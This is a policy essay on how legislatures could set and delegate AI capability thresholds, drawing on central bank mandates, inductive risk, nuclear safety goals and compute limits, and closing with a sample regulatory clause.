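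In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) also warn that capability thresholds can contain hidden decisions about how much risk to tolerate, and they recommend that several groups of stakeholders deliberate before anyone sets a threshold. Discussion among companies, academics and campaigners could expose those decisions, but it would not show that voters agree with them.

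Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests a narrower role for assemblies. They are well suited to judging how much risk society should bear and to setting limits on emergency powers in advance, but diagnosing a technical incident needs speed and specialist knowledge. An assembly on capability lines could, for example, consider whether to delay a useful medical model by six months to halve a small risk of a biological attack, and then whether to do so if a foreign rival would release its own model anyway. If participants from different political parties reached similar answers, and a second assembly reached the same ones, this would be much better evidence than any of the polls that public preferences on this trade-off are settled. However, an assembly of forty people is still a small sample and has no authority to bind everyone else.

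### Can the law settle the price?

A sceptic could say that the agreement found so far is worthless as a case for delegation. Almost everybody opposes catastrophe, just as almost everybody opposes crime, and nobody concludes from this that unelected officials should decide how many police to hire or how long to imprison burglars. If the legislature tells a regulator only to prevent AI catastrophes, the regulator has to decide how much society should give up to prevent them, and it can claim public support for whatever it decides.

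The objection holds for a mandate of that kind, but it does not rule out delegation. Tucker wants a wide public debate before any delegation, and that debate could settle both the aim and how much the public would give up for it. Legislators would have to say what they were prepared to give up, their opponents would attack their position, and voters would learn how the policy affected them. Elected officials would then be responsible for turning the result into a number.

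Parties can even come to agree on a delegation after it becomes law. Britain's Conservatives opposed the Labour government's 1997 decision to let the Bank of England set interest rates, but accepted it in 2000. This is only partly reassuring, because the parties had disagreed mainly about who should pursue low inflation. A Conservative government had already introduced an inflation target in 1992. With AI capability lines, parties would also have to agree on what they were willing to give up to maintain them.

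A narrow vote in the legislature would settle the trade-off in law but not among the public. If the next government had campaigned against the law, an insulated regulator would be imposing one party's preferences on the other. AI also changes quickly, so a delay that seemed minor when the legislature voted might later mean giving up a cure for a disease or a military lead.

A legislature could respond by delegating only as much as people agree on. Suppose most voters in both parties would accept a two-month delay for safety tests but disagree about a year-long one. The law could let an independent body hold back a model for up to two months and require a vote of elected politicians for anything longer.

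## Keeping value choices with elected officials

Even a law that allows only a two-month delay leaves officials to decide when the evidence against a model is strong enough to justify a delay. That decision is partly scientific, but it also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, and scientists have no special authority on that.

### How strong is strong enough?

The classic argument comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Because no evidence ever proves a scientific hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People reasonably want much more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project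 scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

Hempel (1960), in *Science and Human Values*, imagined consulting a perfect scientist who could foresee every consequence of every choice. Even this adviser, he argued, could not tell people which set of consequences they ought to prefer. Hempel also coined the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In his view, values can never count as evidence for a hypothesis, but nobody can write a sensible rule for accepting hypotheses without deciding how bad each error would be.

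A hypothetical test of AI models shows why data alone cannot settle this. Suppose harmless models score 40 on average and dangerous ones 60, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Officials halt any model that scores above a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Harmless models halted (false alarms) | Dangerous models released (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 2% |
| 45 | 31% | 7% |
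| 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 55 | 7% | 31% |

The data determine the percentages but not which row to choose. If testers halved the standard deviation, each type of error would occur only about 2% of the time at a cut-off of 50, but someone would still have to choose the cut-off.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found the same trade-off in research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some unexposed animals get cancer too, so researchers must decide how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as an effect. A stricter standard leads to fewer false alarms but more missed effects.

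Douglas also argues that scientists take such risks long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret the results. Decision-makers may never hear about these choices. In an AI test, for example, someone must decide how skilled the human participants should be, and whether to count an attempt in which the model refused to help but a cleverer user might have got past the refusal.

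One objection is that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let politicians act on it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% still accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 4%. The philosopher Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion, arguing that in practice advisers cannot avoid value judgments when they communicate their results. Dressel, who considers an idealized scientist reasoning with probabilities, concludes that inductive risk is a powerful criticism of the ideal of value-free science but does not completely refute it.

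Reporting a probability is useful in designing a regulator even if Rudner was right. An expert who reports 4% has made many small judgments to reach that figure, but has left somebody else to decide whether 4% is too much.

### What each mistake costs

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that decision. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous and D the cost of halting a model that turns out to be harmless. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous one, over and above what it would have cost to halt it. Releasing the model then has an expected loss of pH, and halting it has an expected loss of (1 − p)D. Halting is better when

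pH > (1 − p)D, or p > D/(D + H)

Suppose a needless halt costs $20 billion in lost sales, delayed research and other benefits, and experts put the probability of danger at 4%.

| Harm if dangerous (H) | Break-even probability | Expected loss from releasing | Expected loss from halting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | About 1% | $80 billion | $19.2 billion | Halt |
| $200 billion | About 9% | $8 billion | $19.2 billion | Release |

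Two officials can therefore give opposite orders even if they agree about the probability and about what would happen. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at about $13 million, and at that rate $2 trillion corresponds to roughly 150,000 deaths. An official who expected the same 150,000 deaths but valued each at a tenth as much would put the total at $200 billion and release the model.

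The costs also determine the best cut-off on the test. Suppose that one model in 25 is dangerous, so the odds of danger before the test are 1 to 24. In the example above, a score of x multiplies these odds by e^(0.2(x − 50)), and officials should halt the model when

(1/24) × e^(0.2(x − 50)) > D/H

The best cut-off is about 43 if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 54 if it is ten times as bad. A technical committee that chooses 54 has in effect judged a miss to be ten times as bad as a false alarm, even if its members never discussed that judgment.

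### Setting the ratio in law

A legislature can take this choice back without learning how to test a model, by specifying how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If that ratio is R, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + R), so an R of 100 gives about 1%. The legislature could also write the break-even probability into law, much as nuclear regulators use numerical safety goals. Experts would then only have to estimate the probability of danger.

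Criminal law divides the work in a similar way. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Courts generally avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt, but the law still sets how sure jurors must be and leaves them to judge the facts.

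A single ratio could not cover every AI model, because a model that might help kill 150 people needs a different break-even point from one that might help kill 150,000. The law would need either a schedule of harms or a value for each death prevented, and experts would have to estimate the size of the harm as well as its probability. Legislators would also have to settle the figures through debate, since pollsters have not asked the public for such specific figures.

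*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty and to harms that nobody can quantify. If a model made it cheap for a government to spy on all its citizens, any dollar figure for H would be close to arbitrary. A legislature could instead prohibit the capability outright, but that would mean deciding that no benefit could ever justify it.

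The probability may be just as hard to estimate. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes often give a very broad plausible range. Suppose the break-even is 1%, and one expert puts the probability of danger at 0.2% while another puts it at 2%. Officials should halt the model if they use the ordinary average, 1.1%, but release it if they use the geometric mean, about 0.6%, which forecasters also use. Raman and colleagues recommend safety margins and erring on the side of safety when the evidence is limited. That may well be wise, but the size of the margin is another judgment about which mistake is worse. If the legislature's ratio already reflects that judgment, experts who add their own margin will count the same concern twice.

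Experts can also change the answer by choosing what to compare a model with. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers increasingly measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Some developers compare a new model with their own previous one, some with competitors' models and others with an earlier state of the world. Suppose each new model adds half a percentage point to the probability of a catastrophe, and the limit is one point. If officials compare each model with its predecessor, six models in a row will pass, although together they add three points. If officials instead compare each model with the world before the first one, the third will fail because the total added risk will have reached 1.5 points. The law therefore has to specify the baseline as well as the ratio, or the regulator can loosen the standard by choosing a different baseline.

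### Fjørtoft's sliding scale

These gaps mean experts will still make some value choices, however carefully legislators write the law. One way to judge when this is a problem is the political scientist Trym Nohr Fjørtoft's sliding scale, on which decisions need more democratic input as inductive risk grows.

Fjørtoft (2023), in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, measures this risk in two dimensions. One is uncertainty, or how likely the body is to be wrong, which depends largely on the kind of expertise it uses. The other is the consequences of its errors, which grow with the seriousness of its field and with its power, so a body that only gives advice can do less damage than one that gives orders.

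| Inductive risk | Fjørtoft's example | What legitimacy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Specialized EU agencies that rely on well-established natural science | Perhaps only openness about value judgments |
| Medium | Central banks, "probably" | Some way to bring democratic values into decisions |
| High | Frontex, the EU's border agency | A robust way to do so, including in the agency's analysis |

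Even regulating everyday products involves some of this risk. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, and months later the EU's food safety authority concluded that it was unlikely to be. The two bodies asked somewhat different questions and used partly different evidence, but Douglas expects values to enter through choices of that kind.

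Fjørtoft ranks central banks higher than their defenders usually do because economic theory could be wrong. The usual case for their independence assumes that low inflation does not reduce employment in the long run. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller estimate that, if there is a lasting trade-off, a strict policy of zero inflation could put 2.3 million Americans out of work and cost over $400 billion a year. The philosopher Gabriele Contessa argues that a narrow focus on price stability caused or worsened a recession in Canada in the 1990s, although the Canadian central bank had expected it to make the economy healthier. The wider powers that central banks acquired after 2008 made their errors even more harmful. Fjørtoft would keep their independence but let central bankers appeal openly to democratic values instead of presenting every argument as one about price stability.

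Fjørtoft argues for more public input where errors would be worst, but this doesn't mean deciding reactor safety by referendum. The public's values should influence how much evidence experts demand, but not what experts conclude the evidence shows. Experts can follow this approach and remain independent of politicians. They should use the public's values rather than their own. Researchers might identify those values through surveys or citizens' forums, then filter out racist values and correct for false beliefs.

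That last step would give agency officials a lot of power. An agency that collects the public's values, decides which are acceptable and works out what people would want if they were better informed could justify almost any ratio. A figure that legislators have voted on is cruder, but voters can see it and know whom to blame. Fjørtoft's method is more useful for the smaller judgments that no statute can anticipate, such as whether to count the model's refusal in the test.

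A body that could halt AI models would rank high on both dimensions, because the science is new and errors in either direction could do great harm. A body that only published test results would rank lower on consequences.

### Who gains and who loses

D and H are totals, and a decision that minimizes the total loss can still put most of that loss on a few people. Under Tucker's fifth criterion, independent agencies may not make big choices about distribution or choices that materially shift political power. Tucker gives tax and social security as examples of policies that these agencies should not set.

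Without such a limit, legislators can hand an agency a dispute they would rather avoid. A review of Tucker's book in The American Interest describes an agency that must extend home ownership, limit risk and protect the financial system, although these aims conflict and the choice between them makes some groups much better off than others. The review argues that Congress has only moved the dispute to the agency, and that this damages the legitimacy of better-justified delegations.

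The political philosopher Peter Dietsch argues that monetary policy breaches Tucker's criterion, and his evidence is strongest for the unusual measures that central banks took after 2008. In *Normative dimensions of central banking*, Dietsch (2017) finds no stable relationship between ordinary interest rate policy and inequality, since lower rates can raise profits faster than wages but can also bring unemployed people back to work. However, in December 2011 and February 2012 the European Central Bank offered commercial banks loans of up to three years at 1%. Banks could buy government bonds that paid slightly more and keep the difference at little risk, which mainly benefited people who already owned capital. When the central bank offered such loans again in 2014, it tied them to lending to businesses and households, excluding loans for house purchases.

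This doesn't show that the earlier loans made poor people worse off. Dietsch acknowledges that if credit would otherwise have dried up, the loans may have prevented a recession that would have increased inequality.

Central bankers could also say that they never chose to enrich anyone, and that Tucker's criterion concerns choices, not side effects. But Money and Banking reads Tucker as wanting to limit even unintended effects on distribution. *Legitimacy Challenges to Central Banks* (Dietsch, 2020) also treats monetary policy's unintended effects on inequality and the environment as threats to central banks' legitimacy. Officials who know about a side effect and go ahead have at least decided to accept it.

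Dietsch considers three institutional remedies that would not require abolishing central bank independence:

- *An integrated approach.* The central bank counts inequality among its own objectives and weighs it against the others.
- *A division of labour.* The central bank keeps its narrow mandate, and the government corrects the effects on inequality through taxes and benefits. Economists and central bankers tend to prefer this.
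- *A conditional duty.* The central bank considers distribution only when it uses instruments that are known to have especially unequal effects.

The integrated approach could in principle find the best overall policy, but it gives unelected officials the choices that Tucker wants to keep from them. The division of labour avoids this but relies on governments to act afterwards, when the people who have gained will feel entitled to their gains. Dietsch does not claim to know which arrangement works best. The conditional duty seems most promising for agencies that usually do routine work but occasionally make a decision with very large effects.

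An AI capability line would have distributive effects of its own, and they would depend on details that look technical.

| Choice | Who is likely to gain | Who is likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Require costly tests before release | Large developers that already run them | Smaller developers |
| Require safeguards that users cannot remove | Developers that keep their models on their own servers | Open-weight developers, who publish models for anyone to download and modify, and the people who build on their work |
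| Withhold help with biology or hacking | People whom an attack would have harmed | Medical researchers, patients and security staff |
| Restrict models in one country only | Foreign developers and perhaps their governments | Domestic developers and their customers |

Requiring safeguards that users cannot remove could amount to a ban on open-weight models above the line, since anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. There may be good reasons for such a ban, but it would settle a dispute about who controls the technology, which cannot be resolved with a test score. A line could also shift political power. If it applied to companies but not to the state's security services, the government would have capabilities that nobody outside it could use or study.

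The division of labour could handle some of these effects. A legislature could subsidize testing for small developers or fund supervised access for medical researchers. But money cannot compensate a patient who died waiting for a treatment, or a country that has fallen behind a military rival. Elected officials should themselves make any choice that would exclude a whole class of developers or give a foreign government an advantage, because a conditional duty to consider distribution is probably not enough in those cases either.

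### Discretion within bounds

Barring experts from any power that involves value judgments would rule out nearly every regulator, as would a strict reading of Samuelson's principle. It also would not keep those judgments with elected officials, because their unelected staff would make many of the decisions about ambiguous test results.

The more practical aim is to ensure that experts' own values rarely decide the outcome. Suppose the legislature has said that a miss is between 50 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The break-even probability is then between about 1% and 2%. If experts estimate a 4% chance of danger, they should halt the model whichever figure in that range they prefer. If they estimate 1.5%, the decision depends on which figure they prefer.

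Officials could run the same check on their methods, for example by averaging the experts' estimates both ways, and state in their decision which judgments affected the result. The law could leave a case to the experts when every reasonable choice gives the same answer, and send it to elected officials when the answers differ and the stakes are large.

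## Writing a clear mandate with a measurable objective

Once elected officials have decided how much risk to accept, they have to write that decision into a law that experts can apply and outsiders can check. This law is the mandate, and it needs five elements.

- *Purpose*: the public problem that the body exists to solve.
- *Objective*: a standard that legislators and the public can understand and that outsiders can monitor.
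- *Powers*: what the body may order. Tucker would not let an independent agency impose ruinous fines, create crimes or restrict people's freedom more than its purpose requires.
- *Boundaries*: the matters that the body must leave to others.
- *Ranking*: which aim comes first when two conflict.

If the objective is vague, officials choose their own aims, or politicians set the aims by choosing the officials. Congress told the SEC to protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly, and help companies raise capital, but never ranked these aims. Tucker noted in 2018 that the Trump administration had appointed a chair who planned to put more weight on raising capital, in the hope of reviving the economy. Congress did not have to vote on that change. A new governor of the Bank of England, by contrast, can disagree with the last one about interest rates but cannot decide to aim for 4% inflation.

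### How existing mandates compare

| Body | Aim | Number | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Price stability, and support for the government's economic policy | 2% inflation, chosen by the Treasury | Price stability first |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Price stability | 1% to 3% inflation with a focus on 2%, chosen by the finance minister | One aim for monetary policy |
| US Federal Reserve | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates | None in law; the bank chose 2% itself | None |
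| US Environmental Protection Agency | Air standards "requisite to protect the public health" with an "adequate margin of safety" | None in law; the agency chooses | Health before wider welfare |
| US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | "Just and reasonable" charges | None in law | One vague standard |

The British text is the most precise of these. By law the Treasury must define price stability at least once a year, which it does in a letter to the Bank. The 2024 letter, *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (Reeves, 2024), sets the target at a 2% rise in consumer prices over 12 months. The committee may miss the target for a while after a shock if hitting it would make output swing too much. But when inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must publish a letter explaining the cause, the committee's response, how soon inflation should return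 to target and what trade-off the committee has made between inflation and output.

Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026) reports that a later chancellor, John Healey, kept both rules in October. The Bank of England (2026) had written one such letter in April, after inflation reached 3.3%, and the governor wrote another in September. The target therefore works even when the Bank misses it, because everyone can see the miss and the Bank has to explain it.

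Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026) reports that many other countries review their central bank's instructions perhaps every five years. Setting the remit annually lets ministers raise the target before an election, which would undermine the commitment. They would have to do so openly, though, and no chancellor has changed the target since 2003.

New Zealand pioneered this kind of mandate. In the first agreement, in 1990, the finance minister and the central bank's governor set a target of 0% to 2% inflation by the end of 1992, and the government could dismiss a governor who missed it. Later governments changed the terms. According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Monetary Policy Remit amended* (2023), a new minister removed the aim of supporting employment, which an earlier government had added, and kept the existing inflation target.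 The target range is the same in the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Statement of performance expectations 2026 to 2027*. The minister, like the Trump administration with the SEC, wanted an agency to weigh its aims differently, but voters in New Zealand could read the change in the mandate itself.

The Federal Reserve has partly made up for its unranked goals by publishing its own interpretation of them. Money and Banking credits this with making the Fed's choices and results easier to monitor. But it also means that outsiders judge the Fed by a standard it wrote itself.

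Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality limits with an "adequate margin of safety", but never decided how large a margin was adequate. Under this wording, the agency lowered its annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. New medical evidence explains some of this change, but without a defined margin, nobody can work out how much came from evidence and how much from officials' values.

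### Can a mandate be narrow?

Van 't Klooster and Monnet (2024), in *Mandates are Never Narrow*, doubt that better drafting can solve this problem. The European Central Bank must pursue price stability first and then support the EU's general economic policies, whose aims include environmental protection, peace and "rich cultural and linguistic diversity". The bank mentioned this second duty in only 11 speeches between 1998 and 2019. After a strategy review in 2021 it took on climate change, although the treaty had not changed. Van 't Klooster and Monnet consider inaction a choice too, so a bank doesn't narrow its mandate by ignoring part of it.

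They also doubt that legislatures can control a central bank by rewriting its aims. In 1977 Congress gave the Federal Reserve a goal of full employment, and within a few years the bank's fight against inflation had helped push unemployment to almost 11%. They see some value in general wording, because it lets a bank respond to events legislators did not foresee.

The Federal Reserve example supports their case less than it seems to, because Congress had not ranked employment against stable prices. A bank that sacrificed one for the other was therefore not clearly disobeying Congress. A numerical target also rules out many choices, even if it leaves many others open. The Bank of England had to weigh inflation against jobs in 2016, but it could not have chosen a permanently higher inflation rate.

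Their remedy is to involve more people in interpreting the mandate. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would propose how the central bank should specify and rank its secondary aims, and an advisory council would analyse alternatives to the bank's plans. They cite the British remit letters as an existing dialogue of a similar kind. A legislature could use the same arrangement for AI. A law would fix the purpose, powers and boundaries for years, and elected officials would update the numbers in a regular public letter.

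### Objectives for harms too rare to count

An inflation target works because new inflation figures come out every month. A legislature could tell a financial regulator to allow no more than one major crisis every 50 years, but after 20 years without a crisis, it would still know little about whether the regulator was succeeding.

Tucker would therefore define financial stability as *resilience*, the financial system's ability to keep providing core services, such as payments and loans, under severe stress. Elected politicians would set or approve the severity of stress it must withstand. He prefers this to asking a regulator to manage booms and busts in credit, because nobody has proposed an objective for that task which outsiders could monitor. Money and Banking has suggested a related measure, GDP at risk, which estimates how far output could fall in an unusually bad year.

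Regulators can check resilience without waiting for a crisis. In its 2023 stress test, the Bank of England calculated how the eight largest British banks would cope if output fell by 5%, unemployment rose to 8.5% and house prices dropped by 31%. The banks' capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, would have fallen from 14.2% of their risk-weighted assets to 10.8%, above the 6.9% the Bank required.

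A stress test can miss risks that its scenario leaves out. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario, interest rates fell close to zero, but Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 partly because rising rates had cut the value of its bonds. The bank had only recently grown large enough to need testing, and transition rules delayed its first test until 2024. Even if it had been tested in 2022, that scenario would have missed its main weakness.

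British law also sets no equivalent of the 2% target for the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for resilience. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), the government asks the committee to target better access to home ownership "without prejudicing financial stability", but leaves it to decide how much extra mortgage risk this permits.

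### The nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission went further in 1986, when it set numerical goals for accidents it hoped would never happen. It started from the principle that living near a nuclear plant should not add significantly to a person's other risks, and defined "significantly" as more than 0.1%.

| Criterion | Approximate limit | How analysts check it |
|---|---|---|
| For people within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident is at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents | 5 in 10 million a year | They simulate how radiation would spread and how many people would escape |
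| For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant is at most 0.1% of their risk from all other causes | 2 in a million a year | They add estimates of how many cancers each dose would cause |
| Subsidiary goal, endorsed in 1990: serious damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | They combine the failure rates of equipment and operators, and compare the results with real accidents |

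The first two limits come from ordinary death rates. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million. That risk is too small to confirm by counting deaths around a plant, so regulators mostly work with core damage, which happens earlier in the chain of events. Commission staff later estimated, using pessimistic assumptions, that core damage would give people living nearby about a 1 in 250 chance of fatal cancer. Multiplying this by 1 in 10,000 gives 4 in 10 million, which is well within the cancer limit.

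Analysts calculate the frequency of core damage by following sequences of failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once every 20 years and that each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 100. If the generators fail independently, the plant loses all power with a frequency of

1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 200,000 per year

But if a single flood can disable both generators, so that they fail together one time in 100, the frequency rises to 1 in 2,000. Something like this happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut off outside power and a tsunami then flooded the backup generators.

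Accidents have badly damaged the cores of at least five commercial reactors (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. This rough rate, about one per 4,000 reactor-years, is worse than the American goal, though most of these reactors never had to meet it.

The goals guide the commission and are not conditions that each plant must meet to get a licence. They also leave out sabotage, because the commission saw no basis for measuring its risk. This is a serious limitation for anyone copying them, since many of the worst AI scenarios involve deliberate misuse of a model. Unlike faulty equipment, attackers look for the weakest point in a plant's defences, so past failure rates are a poor guide to what they will do next.

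The idea of a subsidiary goal is still useful. An AI law needs an equivalent of core damage, an event that comes well before a catastrophe and that testers can observe.

### What an AI line can measure

| Basis for the line | What someone measures | Reliability | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | High, if the developer keeps honest records | New methods get the same ability from less computing |
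| Capability level | Success on set tasks | Moderate; testers can miss abilities that better tools would bring out | Models pass the hardest test available |
| Added risk over a baseline | How much better people do with the model than without it | Moderate in large trials, poor in small ones | The baseline moves |
| Probability and severity of harm | The chance of an attack or accident, and its likely size | Low, with no record of catastrophes | Attackers, defences and models all change |

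**Training compute.** A developer can estimate this before training starts. For a standard language model it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

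Training-compute thresholds, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations and California's 10²⁶, are precise but only loosely related to danger. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵ model two years later with an eighth of the compute, far below either threshold. Compute therefore works best as an easy way to decide which models need testing.

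**Capability level.** Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but they can go out of date within months. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, a model beat its small, weakly defended network for the first time. By 1 December, the institute had reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network, without help, in every completed run. That network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

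The models had some advantages, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended. Even so, the test can no longer distinguish a model that barely completes the task from one that is far more capable. If a legislature had used this network to define the highest of several capability lines in a statute, it would now have no way to draw a higher one. The law should describe the ability that matters, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and let the experts replace the test.

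Individual results can become outdated even sooner. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

A randomized trial can measure **added risk over a baseline** for a particular task. Suppose 30% of novices complete a laboratory procedure without the model and 38% complete it with the model, a difference of eight percentage points. With 120 people in each group, the standard error is about six points, so the true effect could easily be two or fourteen points. Halving the standard error would take four times as many people.

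A body that compares each model only with its predecessor can let total risk rise gradually, so the law should fix the baseline. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to use over time. If the law specifies novices without AI, testers will eventually struggle to find people who haven't already learned some of the relevant biology from a chatbot.

Other industries set limits directly on the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. They also cite British nuclear regulation, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

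An AI law would first have to choose a unit for its risk limit that is as natural as the flight-hour is in aviation. If the law allows each model a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, and twenty such models are on the market, the total risk could reach 1 in 500 per year.

Someone then has to estimate the probability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked variables and recalculate the total when new evidence arrives. As a minimal example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can write expert-quality phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords). A campaign succeeds 30% of the time with expert messages and 5% without them. The overall chance of success is

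0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

If new tests raise the 20% to 80%, the answer becomes 25%.

Analysts using this method must state their assumptions, so a critic can challenge one number instead of the whole conclusion. But data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to rely partly on expert opinion and to answer only narrow questions. If the 30% in the example was a guess and the true figure is 15%, the final answer falls from 25% to 13%. Analysts can correct such guesses about phishing because it happens every day, but they would have far less evidence for correcting guesses about a biological attack aided by an AI model.

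### How precise developers' own thresholds are

AI companies have been writing capability thresholds since 2023, but few of these thresholds would meet Tucker's standard for an objective. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for a model's risk. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, or set a measurable target for a released model's safeguards, such as the share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed.

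The audit covers what the companies had written in 2025, not what they did, and the scoring involved judgment. A careful company could have a poor document, but a document that outsiders cannot test is still a poor basis for regulation. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A prosecutor would find it hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act when a model provides "meaningful uplift".

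Some AI companies have used numbers to define risks. Jackson and colleagues found that Magic, a small developer, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain cyberattacks, and that Meta refers to software flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. xAI defines a catastrophe as over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. This specifies the severity but not how likely such an event may be. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled the speed of important hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. The figure may have been a bad measure, but a regulator under a legal mandate would have had to defend the change.

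### A bad clause and a good one

A legislature in a hurry might write something like this:

> The Authority shall ensure that advanced AI is safe and serves the public interest, having regard to innovation, competitiveness, security and fundamental rights. It may take any measure it considers appropriate against a model that poses a significant risk.

Most legislators could vote for this because it settles none of their disagreements. A better clause would cover one danger at a time. The following example uses invented figures, some of them from earlier examples.

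> 1. The Authority's purpose is to prevent AI models from helping people carry out biological attacks that kill 1,000 people or more.
> 2. Its objective is that no single model's release raises the annual chance of such an attack by more than 1 in 10,000.
> 3. A model crosses the line if there is more than a 10% chance that it raises novices' success rate at a designated laboratory procedure by over ten percentage points, compared with novices who use no AI.
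> 4. If a model crosses the line, the Authority may delay its release for up to two months.
> 5. The Authority may not delay a release because of the model's effects on jobs, copyright or political debate.
> 6. Among measures that meet the objective, the Authority shall choose the one that burdens developers and users least.
> 7. The Authority chooses the laboratory procedure and shall replace it when it no longer predicts the danger. A test result lapses when the developer materially changes the model. The government shall restate the figures in items 2 and 3 every year, after the Authority publishes its advice.

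| Element | Bad clause | Good clause |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety and the public interest | One named danger |
| Objective | No "significant" risk | A probability, a severity and a test that outsiders can repeat |
| Powers | Anything "appropriate" | A delay of up to two months |
| Boundaries | None | Three excluded grounds |
| Ranking | Four considerations in no order | Safety objective first, then cost |
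| Change over time | Officials or a new chair can reinterpret the words | Experts update the test; elected officials update the figures |

Item 3 serves the same function as core damage in nuclear regulation. It also makes the legislators' value judgment open, since a 10% cut-off implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. In the trial with 120 people per group, a measured increase of six points would leave about a 25% chance that the true increase was above ten points, so the model would cross the line. With 480 people per group, the same result would leave only about a 9% chance, and the developer could release the model. Companies would therefore have a reason to pay for better tests.

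The weakest part of the good clause is the link between items 2 and 3. The ten-point line still depends on the experts' estimate of how often a novice who can complete the procedure would then carry out a successful attack. If they revised that estimate, item 7 would require them to argue publicly for a new line and persuade elected officials to adopt it.

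## Protecting the body from politicians and from industry

Officials with a clear mandate may still give way when a president wants a favoured company's model released, or when the company might offer them their next job. Five design choices protect them from politicians, and each takes some control away from elected leaders.

| Protection | Pressure it resists | Price in democratic control |
|---|---|---|
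| Long, staggered terms | A new leader replacing the whole body at once | Voters may wait years for a change of policy |
| Appointment by more than one authority | One politician filling the body with loyalists | Seats stay empty when the authorities disagree |
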